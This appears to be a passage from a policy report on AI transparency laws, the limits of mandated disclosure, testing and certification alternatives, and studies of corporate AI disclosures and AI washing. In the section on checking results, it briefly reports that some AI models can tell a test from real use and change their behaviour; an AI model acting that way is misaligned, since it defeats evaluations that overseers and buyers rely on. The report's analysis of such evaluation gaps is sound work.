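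The GDPR indirectly requires some companies to reveal whether people or software do the work, since they must disclose when a decision is fully automated. They must still do so if an employee merely approves whatever the software recommends. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But if a person really weighs the evidence and decides, this disclosure requirement doesn't apply, and the company need not explain how the software influenced that person.

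Colorado's new act will apply even when a person makes the final decision, as long as software materially influences it. Suppose a landlord uses software that scores prospective tenants. The landlord must first give notice that it uses the software, and a prominent public notice or link is enough. If the landlord then turns someone down, it has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The applicant can also correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, which the landlord must offer only as far as is "commercially reasonable".

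New York City has enforced an older and narrower law, Local Law 144, since July 2023. It covers employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. At least ten business days before using such a tool, they must tell candidates who live in the city that they will use it and which qualifications and characteristics it will assess. They must also disclose the type and source of the tool's data. But the law applies only if the tool replaces human judgement or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, the law doesn't cover an employer that gives the tool's score no more weight than any other factor and doesn't let it overrule human conclusions.

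Local Law 144 also requires an independent auditor to examine the tool for bias within the year before its use, and the employer to publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good employees, so even a tool that picked candidates at random would have ratios close to 1.

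The city's consumer protection department can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so an employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe up to $374,000 ($500 + 249 × $1,500). A fine that large would hurt a small employer, but the department can impose it only if someone discovers the violation.

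### What the public can read about AI models

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers who make generative AI available to Californians to publish a summary of the data used to develop it. The summary must cover 12 subjects, including who owns or supplied the data, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022. It also applies to companies that substantially modify someone else's system, which can include fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples).

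AB 2013 doesn't require a developer to publish an error rate or explain its technique. It also doesn't set a penalty or specify who enforces it. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's general unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A large developer might rather pay that than reveal where it got valuable data.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The summary follows a European Commission template and lists the most heavily used websites. Providers must also prepare two documents that the public doesn't see. The first describes the model's architecture, training process, data and computing power, and goes to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request. The second is shorter and explains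 to companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do. Providers of most free, open-source models don't have to prepare either document, but must still publish the summary.

The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 53, which has applied since August 2, 2025. Models released before that date have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission enforces the article and has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million since August 2, 2026. It has not requested official standards for these models. The European Parliament's researchers note that the Commission instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice, but that following the code doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

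California's SB 53, which also took effect on January 1, 2026, concerns the risk of catastrophe. It applies to "frontier" developers, which have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI helping someone make a weapon that kills more than 50 people, and a summary of their assessment of those risks for each new model. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days.

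SB 53 also forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, which bans one form of AI washing. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from large developers. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2% of revenue, compared with the EU's 3%. SB 53 requires little disclosure about how the models work. A reader could learn how a company decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, but not what data or technique produced the model.

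### What the invoice service would have to disclose

Most of these laws wouldn't apply to the invoice-reading service if it rented a language model, sent doubtful scans to an outside contractor's typists, and sold to businesses in Europe, South Korea and the United States.

The service is not high-risk under the EU's AI Act, because reading invoices is not among the uses listed in Annex III. Even in a sensitive area such as hiring, the act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. Its preamble gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data, which is almost exactly what an invoice reader does. Colorado's act similarly excludes narrow data-processing functions that make no prediction or inference about a consumer. So neither law would require the company to disclose the service's accuracy or known limitations. The GDPR's right to an explanation wouldn't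 apply either, because the service doesn't make decisions about people. Article 50 of the AI Act would matter mainly if the company added a chatbot to answer customers' questions.

The invoice company would still have to tell South Korean customers that its service relies on generative AI, which is true but leaves out the typists. If the company had fine-tuned the rented model, it might also have to post a training-data summary under California's AB 2013. The model's developer would have to publish its own summary under Article 53. But none of the AI laws here requires the invoice company to name that developer to its customers, so they may not know whose summary to read.

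European customers might learn the most from a data protection rule that isn't specific to AI. A bill from a self-employed plumber contains personal data, such as a name and a bank account number. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a company that processes such data for a customer needs the customer's written authorisation before passing it to another company for processing. The invoice service would need this authorisation to use the typists' employer, and also the model's developer if the scans go to the developer's computers. Customers could then learn that these companies are involved, but not that typists handle 30 of every 100 invoices. If the typists worked directly for the invoice service, customers wouldn't learn about them through Article 28.

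None of these disclosure laws would require the company to tell customers its objective either, even if the service recommended which bills to pay first and earned a commission from a lender on the result. The EU's technical file does cover objectives, but it is required only for high-risk systems, and only regulators see it.

More would have to be disclosed if the company adapted its software to read loan applicants' payslips and recommend whom a bank should refuse. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers credit scoring, so from December 2027 a regulator could examine the software's technique, data and objective, and the bank would get an accuracy figure. In Colorado, people whom the bank refused could generally find out the software's name and developer. These legislatures have thus concentrated on decisions that could seriously harm individuals, rather than on businesses that pay for automation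 when typists are doing the work.

None of these laws directly requires sellers to disclose whether people or AI do the work. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2025, comes closer for call centers. It would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI, and require human agents to disclose their location. It would not help customers who have no contact with the people doing the work, such as workers typing up their invoices.

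### The laws compared

| Law | Who discloses | What they disclose | To whom | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 11 | Providers of high-risk systems | Borrowed models, technique, data, objective, test results | Authorities, on request | Mostly the provider itself, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2, 2027 (Annex III); August 2, 2028 (products) |
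| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Accuracy, limits, some data | Deployers | As for Article 11 | €15 million or 3% | As for Article 11 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers and deployers | That AI is present or made the content | People who use the system or see its output | National authorities | €15 million or 3% | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marking by older systems |
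| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models | Technique, data, objective | Authorities and product makers; public summary of data only | European Commission | €15 million or 3% | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for older models |
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Companies making fully automated decisions | That the decision is automated, its logic, personal data used | The person affected | Data protection authorities and courts | €20 million or 4% | May 25, 2018 |
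| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI | Training data | The public | No enforcer named | None stated | January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Intended uses, catastrophic risks, safety incidents | The public and state officials | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and deployers | Data categories and limits; software's role, name and developer | Deployers; people affected | Attorney general | $20,000 per violation | January 1, 2027 |
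| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Use of the tool, data sources, bias audit results | Candidates and the public | Independent auditor; city consumer protection department | $1,500 per violation | January 2023; enforced since July 2023 |
| US health software rule | Developers of certified software | Developer, funder, data, validation, performance | Hospitals and clinicians | Certification bodies and ONC | Loss of certification | January 2025; ends December 28, 2026 |
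| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies offering AI products | Use of generative or high-impact AI; for high-impact AI, main criteria and data | Users | Science ministry | 30 million won | January 22, 2026; no fines for at least a year |

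## The case that required disclosure turns into boilerplate and results should be tested instead

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the American law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) concluded that disclosure rules generally fail to inform people or improve their decisions. They surveyed research on loan terms, medical consent forms, contract small print and many other required disclosures. They think people rarely read, understand and act on what they are given, but Colorado's new act assumes that deployers will do so when they receive a statement of a system's known limitations.

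People skip most disclosures, and those who read them often misunderstand them. Under EU guidelines, a "common" side effect is one that 1% to 10% of a medicine's users get. In one study, patients took the word to mean about 45%, and doctors about 25%. People would probably also misjudge how often an AI invoice tool makes mistakes if a notice said it "occasionally" misreads handwriting.

Even a well-written disclosure competes with all the others for readers' attention. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, gives the example of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's simplified mortgage form, which scored well in careful lab tests. It is one of at least 50 forms, running to more than 100 pages, that a borrower gets when signing a mortgage. Lawmakers who add a disclosure rarely consider that it draws attention away from the rest.

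This argument is about standard information given to people who aren't experts. It is weaker for an auditor or a hospital committee, whose job includes reading such information. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* also argues that the two professors overreach by ignoring many cases where disclosure seems to work. The professors also don't recommend testing or any other single replacement. The case for testing therefore depends on the further claims that disclosures will contain no useful information even for those who read them, and that measuring results would work better.

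### How boilerplate arises

Suppose a law requires every AI company to "describe the role of people in operating its system". The law doesn't specify which facts to disclose, because legislators can't foresee every product. The invoice company's engineers draft an honest statement that a contractor's staff type in 30 of every 100 invoices. The company's lawyer points out that if the share rises to 40 at the end of the month, the statement will be false and a customer could sue. The lawyer prefers "human personnel may assist with certain aspects of processing", which is true whether the staff type one invoice or all of them.

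American securities law seems to reward this kind of caution. Since 2005 the SEC has required listed companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Under a 1995 statute, these warnings can protect a company from lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but only if the warnings are "meaningful", and Congress said that boilerplate would not qualify. Yet *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined judges' rulings on such warnings and found that longer and vaguer ones fared better. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for vagueness was associated with a 13.7% lower probability that a judge would find the warnings inadequate, and the same move for length with a 7.6% lower probability. Judges who ruled against a company most often said it had left out an important risk, which a vague warning is less likely to do. The correlation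 doesn't prove that vagueness won the cases, because the vague warnings may also have been better in some way the study didn't measure.

Disclosing nothing can be safer still for a company. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), investors sued a company for not disclosing how a new international rule would affect a subsidiary. The Supreme Court held that private investors can use Rule 10b-5(b) to sue over a half-truth but not over a pure omission, even if SEC rules required the missing information. A company that describes its typists but leaves out the night shift thus gives investors more grounds to sue than one that never mentions typists. The SEC can still punish the silent company for breaking its disclosure rules.

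Once one company's wording has survived a legal challenge, others copy it. Allen Matkins' *Boilerplate Risk Factors* describes a study by four law professors of what 3,000 companies told investors about Covid-19 from 2020 to 2023. The study found "follow the leader" copying and text that was slow to change when the facts did. Copying makes legal sense because judges look at what other judges have accepted. In one case, a court approved a company's warnings partly because they were "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had already allowed.

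Regulators do little to stop this, because checking that a paragraph exists takes much less work than checking whether it is true or useful. The 2018 study of risk warnings found that the SEC was less likely to query a company whose wording resembled its industry's, though the difference was only about 0.5%. *The disclosure quality consequences of copying standard-setter guidance* similarly found that companies that copied the accounting standard-setter's guidance into their financial reports gave less specific information and received fewer letters from the SEC.

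Food labels, which many people cite as a model for AI disclosure, can also be unreliable, even though they consist of numbers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling. An AI regulator could easily neglect testing too. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes ways to check compliance with the act, some of which check only whether a description of the data is accessible or whether the provider has disclosed limitations. An uninformative document could pass both checks, although the proposal also includes tests of the system itself.

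Boilerplate is not inevitable, however, and it can be expensive. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) analysed 20 years of documents for companies' first share sales. An extra 10% of boilerplate saved about $65,000 in legal fees but was associated with as much as $5 million to $6 million in lost value for the company, and with more lawsuits. This is consistent with the finding about judges, which concerns companies that investors have already sued. Investors apparently penalise vagueness, at least when a lot of money is at stake, but a shopkeeper choosing a $49 subscription probably won't.

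A requirement can also improve what the least careful companies write. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Shift from Voluntary to Mandatory Disclosure of Risk Factors*, compared companies' risk warnings before and after the SEC made them compulsory. While warnings were voluntary, companies with little to fear from lawsuits disclosed fewer risks than others, used less readable language, and updated their warnings less. After the rule took effect, they improved and the gap narrowed, according to the abstract of the full study, *Carrot or Stick?*. Repeated text can still be informative, since a mutual fund that hasn't changed its strategy has little reason to describe it differently. *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* finds that funds reuse about 80% of the wording on their strategies and risks from year to year, and defends the practice.

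### Why a good description may not predict failures

Supporters of testing argue that even if the invoice company described its technology truthfully and in detail, a buyer would still not know when it fails. A buyer can sometimes predict this for software that follows fixed rules, such as looking for the word "Total", but a large neural network has no such rules to read. Its makers choose its structure and training examples, and training then sets billions of numbers that together determine the output. Two companies could both truthfully disclose "a large neural network trained on a million invoices", yet one product might confuse European and American dates while the other didn't. Even the makers would have to run the software on invoices to find this out.

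Experts generally accept that developers cannot always predict how their models will behave. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, describes the behaviour of general-purpose models as "often difficult to predict, even for developers". Descriptions of training data are also a poor guide to whether a system is biased. Shen and colleagues point out that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased system, because a developer can give some examples more weight than others during training.

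This argument is strong against requiring companies to describe their technique, and fairly strong against relying on summaries of their data. But it doesn't apply to hidden staff, a rented model or a lender's commission. A company can disclose these without predicting anything, and an accuracy test would miss them.

### Ways of checking results

An independent laboratory could test an advertised accuracy figure by collecting invoices the seller has never seen, establishing the right answers, and comparing them with the service's output. If the true accuracy is 99%, a test on 1,000 random invoices will usually give a result within about 0.6 percentage points of it, which is precise enough to detect a service that gets only 95% right.

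The result holds only for invoices like those in the test, and Workado's figure went wrong because of the same kind of limit. Suppose a service reads 99% of printed invoices correctly but only 79% of handwritten ones. If 5% of the test invoices are handwritten, it scores 98%. It would score 89% for a builder's merchant that receives half its invoices handwritten.

Sellers can also tune their products to a test, or train on its questions if they obtain them, and outsiders find this hard to detect. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) therefore recommends disclosing how hard the questions are, who wrote them, whether anyone has checked for leaks into training data, and when the test last changed, while the questions themselves can stay secret. So even the testing position depends on some disclosure about the test rather than the product. A seller that knows the test date could also put extra typists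 on duty that day. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) notes that some AI models can distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour. The safety report itself warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

A warranty makes the seller pay for errors, so the buyer doesn't need to know how the system works or trust anyone's test. Suppose a seller charges 50 cents an invoice and promises $5 for each one it gets wrong. At 99% accuracy, the promise costs an average of 5 cents an invoice. At 84%, it costs 80 cents, so the seller loses at least 30 cents an invoice on average. A seller with an inaccurate system can easily copy a good seller's disclosure but can't afford to copy its warranty. But the buyer has to notice the errors and prove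 them, and sellers tend to cap what they owe.

A free trial is the test closest to the buyer's real use, because the buyer supplies the documents. It reveals common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If a service makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 invoices, such as paying a bill 100 times over, a buyer who tries it on 500 has only about a 5% chance of seeing the mistake. The seller may also give trial customers more human help than it gives paying customers.

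Large buyers can run their own tests before they sign a contract. A city could give every bidder the same 2,000 old invoices, whose contents it has already checked, and reject any bidder whose system misreads too many. The city can then compare bidders on relevant documents, but testing takes staff and expertise that small buyers lack. Public bodies often ask vendors for test results instead. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) graded vendors' answers to such questions and found none that gave both full results and the method behind them. A buyer that asks for test results without running its own test can get boilerplate too.

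Certification lets small buyers share the cost of testing. A certifier tests the product once and lets the seller display a mark if it passes. But the seller usually pays, so certifiers have a reason to be lenient. The mark also doesn't show whether a product barely passed or passed easily. And if the invoice company's supplier replaces the model a month later, the certificate still describes the old version.

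### What happened with restaurant grades

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles are the best reply to the critics of disclosure. In November 1997 a local television station used hidden cameras to show filthy kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window, and the cards appeared from January 1998. Inspectors had visited for years, but their results had been less visible to diners.

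Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied the change using inspection records, tax data on restaurants' revenue, and hospital admissions. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score. Afterwards, an A grade brought in about 5% more than a B. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20%. They needed this last result to show that kitchens had become cleaner, because scores could also have risen if inspectors had become more generous.

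The study, published in 2003, became the standard example of disclosure that works, and nearly 30 places worldwide have since adopted restaurant grading. But the hospital result has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from 1995–1999 to 1983–2009. They found that southern California had suffered the state's largest recorded salmonella outbreak, which peaked in 1994, so admissions in Los Angeles were already falling when grading began. Comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California, which had largely escaped the outbreak, made the grade cards look effective. When they applied the original method to southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect.

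Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that admissions in Los Angeles still fell relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spread there. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible, and their argument is stronger. The benefits would have had to spread across ten counties and more than 55,000 square miles in the first quarter of 1998, before inspectors had graded most restaurants in Los Angeles. A contaminated egg supply explains the regional pattern much better.

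Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. The revenue finding still suggests that diners used the grades, but without the hospital result, the higher scores could reflect either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Research by Ho, cited by the Transparency Policy Project, found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York, which makes leniency a real possibility. A health benefit also remains possible, since a later New York study linked letter grades to fewer salmonella cases, according to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018).

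An experiment with the review site Yelp supports the narrower claim that people respond to simple information when they are choosing. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing San Francisco's hygiene scores on the site cut people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning that appeared only on the worst restaurants' pages cut purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received the warning were also less likely to get a second one.

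### What an AI disclosure would need in common with a restaurant grade

For a restaurant hygiene grade, an official inspects how the kitchen works and reduces the findings to a letter. The grade doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute, because it relies on neither the restaurant's own description of its kitchen nor a count of customers who fell ill. A similar scheme for AI would have an outsider check a few facts about how the system works, and could report a test result beside them.

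The invoice company might have to state on its pricing page that people typed 30 of every 100 invoices last quarter, and that the service read 96 of 100 invoices perfectly in a standard test. The law would define both figures so that no seller could choose a flattering measure, as Presto did. Competitors could not copy the numbers without lying. Because the first figure covers a past period, it would stay true even if the share rose to 40 the next month, so the lawyer would lose the main reason to be vague. An inspector could check that figure against the contractor's bills without warning the company, and the company would repeat the test whenever its model changed.

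Companies would have to put generic warnings somewhere else, or the two figures would be hard to find. Allen Matkins suggests that the SEC publish a list of standard risks for companies to cite in securities filings, so that they write only about risks not on the list. An AI regulator could publish a similar list that includes warnings such as "our AI may make errors".

Such a label suits a product with one job and buyers who want much the same thing. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that grades might not work for health insurers, because some customers want low prices and others want good care at any price, and because insurers might change their behaviour to suit the grading criteria. A general chatbot is harder to grade than a health insurer because one customer uses it to plan dinners and another to check contracts, so a single grade would help neither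 of them much.

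## Whether the disclosures made so far say anything specific

Supporters of the testing position predict that companies will respond to a disclosure requirement with boilerplate. Companies have now published enough to check this prediction. Thousands discuss AI in their annual reports, and developers have begun to publish the training data summaries that California and the European Union require. Most of this text is vague, but companies are much more specific about some subjects than others, which helps explain the vagueness.

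### A test for boilerplate

A simple way to recognise boilerplate is to check whether a sentence would still be true with a competitor's name on it. Any competitor could truthfully warn that its software may make errors, but almost none could say, "Contract staff typed 30 of every 100 invoices last quarter."

Meta's annual report for 2024 warns that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". Any company that uses AI could say this. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) contrast it with a more concrete warning from Cognizant, an IT services company, that uncertainty about the safety of new AI applications "requires significant investment to test for security, accuracy, bias, and other variables". This lists what Cognizant tests for, but a competitor such as Infosys could probably say the same, so strictly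 speaking it isn't specific to Cognizant either.

Presto's disclosure that more than 70% of its drive-through orders needed a human agent is a better example of a statement that passes the test. A competitor could not have copied it without counting its own orders. But the figure covered only a few of Presto's restaurants, which shows that a statement can be specific enough to pass and still mislead.

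Specificity is also a matter of degree, since a sentence that half of a company's competitors could truthfully print still distinguishes the company from the other half.

### AI in American annual reports

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the share of US companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. They collected more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 US-listed companies had filed with the SEC on Form 10-K. They counted a company as mentioning AI risk if the section on risks contained a term such as "machine learning" or "chatbot". When they checked 385 matches by hand, only two had nothing to do with AI.

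The 43% is therefore a sound count of companies that mention AI among their risks, but one sentence is enough to qualify. An oil company that warns of hackers using AI counts the same as a company whose only product is an AI system. The average in 2024 was 2.7 different sentences on AI risk per company. Of all companies, 26% mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, while only 7% did the reverse. Bloomberg Law's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* describes a similar shift among the large companies of the S&P 500 index, which discussed AI mainly in the business section until 2022 and mainly under risks by 2024. Companies may have become more worried, but adding a warning also carries little legal risk, since shareholders rarely sue a company for warning them too much.

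To find out what the warnings contained, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from 50 companies: the ten largest technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to list AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Broad boilerplate was common in all three groups. The technology companies tended to attribute harm to other people's misuse of AI rather than to their own systems. The researchers did not count how many sentences were boilerplate, a limitation they acknowledge, so their results don't show how many of the 43% disclosed anything specific to themselves.

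Later counts are higher, but they cover only large companies, so they don't continue the earlier series. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that the share of S&P 500 companies reporting AI-related risks rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Autonomy's *Their capital at risk* (July 2025) reported that 380 of the 500 companies had added or expanded text on AI risk in the previous year.

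The most recent American study, Karasan's *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), measures how much of the text describes AI that a company is using. It covers about 33,000 annual, quarterly and other reports filed from 2017 to 2025 by companies that were in the S&P 500 at some point in that period. A keyword search found 26,279 passages about AI. Karasan counted a passage as "operational" if it identified the company or one of its units, an AI technology and its purpose, and stated that the technology was already in use rather than planned.

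Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the share of AI passages that described AI in use fell from 25.8% to 13.5%. The number of such passages rose from 7.6 to 24.9 per 100 filings, but the total number of AI passages rose faster, from 29 to 185. The average annual report went from about one AI passage to more than eight, of which slightly more than one described AI in use. An investor who wants to know what a company does with AI is therefore more likely to find something than before 2023, but has to read much more to find it.

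The extra text was mostly general. The share of passages describing plans stayed at 6% to 7%, while the share that was general or uncertain rose from 66% to 81%. Karasan also found that the number of AI passages per filing jumped by about 60% in 2023 while operational passages stayed flat, and that operational passages then roughly tripled in 2024. One would expect this pattern if many companies began discussing ChatGPT one year and using something like it the next, so the falling share of operational passages is not in itself evidence of AI washing.

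Karasan used a small language model to sort the passages, and it missed almost half of the operational ones. He corrected for this with 1,000 passages that a human annotator had checked. The correction leaves a wide margin of error. For annual reports, the operational share probably fell by 4 to 18 percentage points.

A disclosure can also count as operational more easily than it can pass the boilerplate test. Karasan's example of an operational disclosure is that a company uses machine learning to route customer requests, which is true of many companies. But a passage about a particular risk or investment could be specific without being operational. The 13.5% is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the text is specific.

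### The one study that rates specificity

*The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) measured the specificity of AI disclosures directly, using a language model to rate those in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The model rated a disclosure as boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in any report, and as substantive if it described a specific mechanism and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. The paper's example of a substantive disclosure is a company's statement that it has allocated £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated date.

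In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020. Only 67 of the 643 reports that mentioned the risk received a substantive rating for it. Those 67 made up 4.3% of all reports.

Jaworski and Sutton conclude that pure boilerplate is rare, at about 11% of the reports that mention AI risk. They put another 78.5% in a middle category for disclosures that identify an area of risk without explaining how the harm would happen or what the company is doing about it. Their example, "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations", would be just as true of a competitor. For anyone comparing two companies, the middle category should count as boilerplate too, which raises the proportion to about 90%.

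But the 4.3% figure is probably somewhat too low, because Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received. A report with one precise paragraph and three vague ones did not count as substantive. They also describe the ratings as approximate.

Specific disclosures have grown about as fast as vague ones. The share of reports rated substantive on AI risk rose from 0.3% to 4.3% in five years, roughly the same proportional increase as in mentions of the risk. The exact growth rate is unreliable because the starting share represents only about three reports. But since 2023, the substantive share of reports mentioning AI risk has stayed near 10%, so specific disclosure has become neither more nor less common among the companies that raise the subject, even as more of them do.

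Companies were much more forthcoming about their own use of AI than about its risks. About 34% of the reports that described using AI were rated substantive on that subject, compared with 10% for risk. Companies disclosed almost nothing about failures. Jaworski and Sutton found that only four of the 9,821 reports described harm that AI had actually caused.

### Comparing talk with investment in China

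A specific statement may still be false, so some researchers compare what companies say about AI with what they spend on it. The most detailed attempt, *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (Wen and Guo, 2026), covers about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China from 2018 to mid-2025, excluding financial and software companies.

Wen and Guo gave each company two scores every quarter. One, the talk score, is the density of AI terms in the company's reports and investor presentations, multiplied by (1 + E). E is an exaggeration score from 0 to 1, which a model that can read images assigns by comparing the charts with the text around them. A company with grand text and generic stock images can therefore score up to twice as high as one with the same text and detailed charts.

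The action score combines three measures: the share of a company's new patents that are for inventions rather than minor designs, its spending on software, data and similar assets relative to sales, and the share of its pay that goes to research staff. Patents for inventions count because they must pass a substantive examination.

Companies that talked more about AI invested slightly more than others. But when a given company increased its talk, its action score did not rise over the next year. Among companies short of finance, a one-standard-deviation increase in talk preceded a very small fall in action, about 0.02 standard deviations, three quarters later. Wen and Guo conclude that there is a systematic gap between rhetoric and investment.

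That conclusion depends heavily on the action score, which includes nothing specific to AI. A maker of industrial pumps could score well by patenting pumps and hiring pump engineers. A retailer that rents a language model and uses it for everything could score badly, because it has bought a service instead of building up patents, assets and research staff. If the score is a poor measure of investment in AI, what companies say about AI would fail to predict it even if they were all telling the truth. The talk score is also weak, because the image model looks for technical diagrams and performance figures that match the text, so a company that invents both could look honest.

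Wen and Guo also flag a company as AI washing if its talk is in the top 30% of its industry and its action over the following year is in the bottom half. This flags 12.4% of their observations, which they present as evidence of how common the practice is. But if talk and action were unrelated, the same cut-offs would flag about 15% (0.30 × 0.50). The 12.4% is lower because companies that talk more also invest slightly more. The figure mostly reflects the cut-offs Wen and Guo chose, so it doesn't measure the share of Chinese companies that lie about AI.

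The companies the flag picks out had also written more about blockchain and the metaverse between 2017 and 2021 than others in their industries, with no sign afterwards of related business. This is better evidence that the flag detects something. A habit of following fashions gives a regulator good reason to look more closely, though it does not prove deception about AI.

Hiring for AI jobs would be a more direct measure. A second study, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026), added AI job advertisements, AI patents and purchases of computing equipment, and trained software to detect AI washing from 88,412 quarterly observations. It treated companies in the top quarter for AI talk and the bottom quarter for AI investment as suspected cases, and experts then reviewed a sample. The software was later given investment data too, so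 part of its success may come from relearning the rule used to select those cases.

Wen and Guo also report an oddly high number of suspects, 21,847. The two cut-offs could select at most 25% of the observations, or about 22,100, and only if every company in the top quarter for talk were in the bottom quarter for investment. If talk and investment were unrelated, they would select about 5,500. The reported number would mean that almost all the companies talking most about AI were investing least in it, which is hard to reconcile with Wen and Guo's other study. The broader data are an improvement in principle, but this study's results are not a reliable guide to how common AI washing is.

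### Training-data summaries in California and Europe

The summaries that developers have published under California's AB 2013 are mostly general, though what a reader can learn varies by developer.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* opens with a list of data types: publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (software-generated) data. It gives the scale as "trillions of tokens", the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A reader learns the broad categories but not which partners supplied data or how much came from each source. The list would be nearly as accurate for Anthropic, whose own notice on how it trains its models also includes public web pages, datasets from other organisations and data from users. Anthropic's notice does include some useful details. It mentions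 physical texts, and it states that the company trains on conversations if the user has opted in or submitted them as feedback, or if they were flagged for breaking its rules. Users can apply this information when they want to keep a conversation out of training.

Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes the company's data as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary", which would be true of most developers' data. It is more specific about the proprietary data, which include "synthetic distilled data". Distillation usually means training one model on another's output, so Inflection may have trained its models this way, but the statement doesn't identify the other model or its developer. It gives the data's purpose as furthering Inflection's mission to unite emotional intelligence with ordinary intelligence. Few competitors would describe their purpose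 that way, so in a sense the description passes the boilerplate test, but it is a slogan that gives no information about the data.

QuillBot, which makes a writing assistant, gives its customers more specific information. Its *How was your training data acquired* discloses that "internal specialists" annotate user data and that other companies' models generated some of the synthetic data. A lawyer who pastes a confidential letter into QuillBot can infer that an employee might read it. But QuillBot doesn't name the other companies' models or say how much user data its staff look at.

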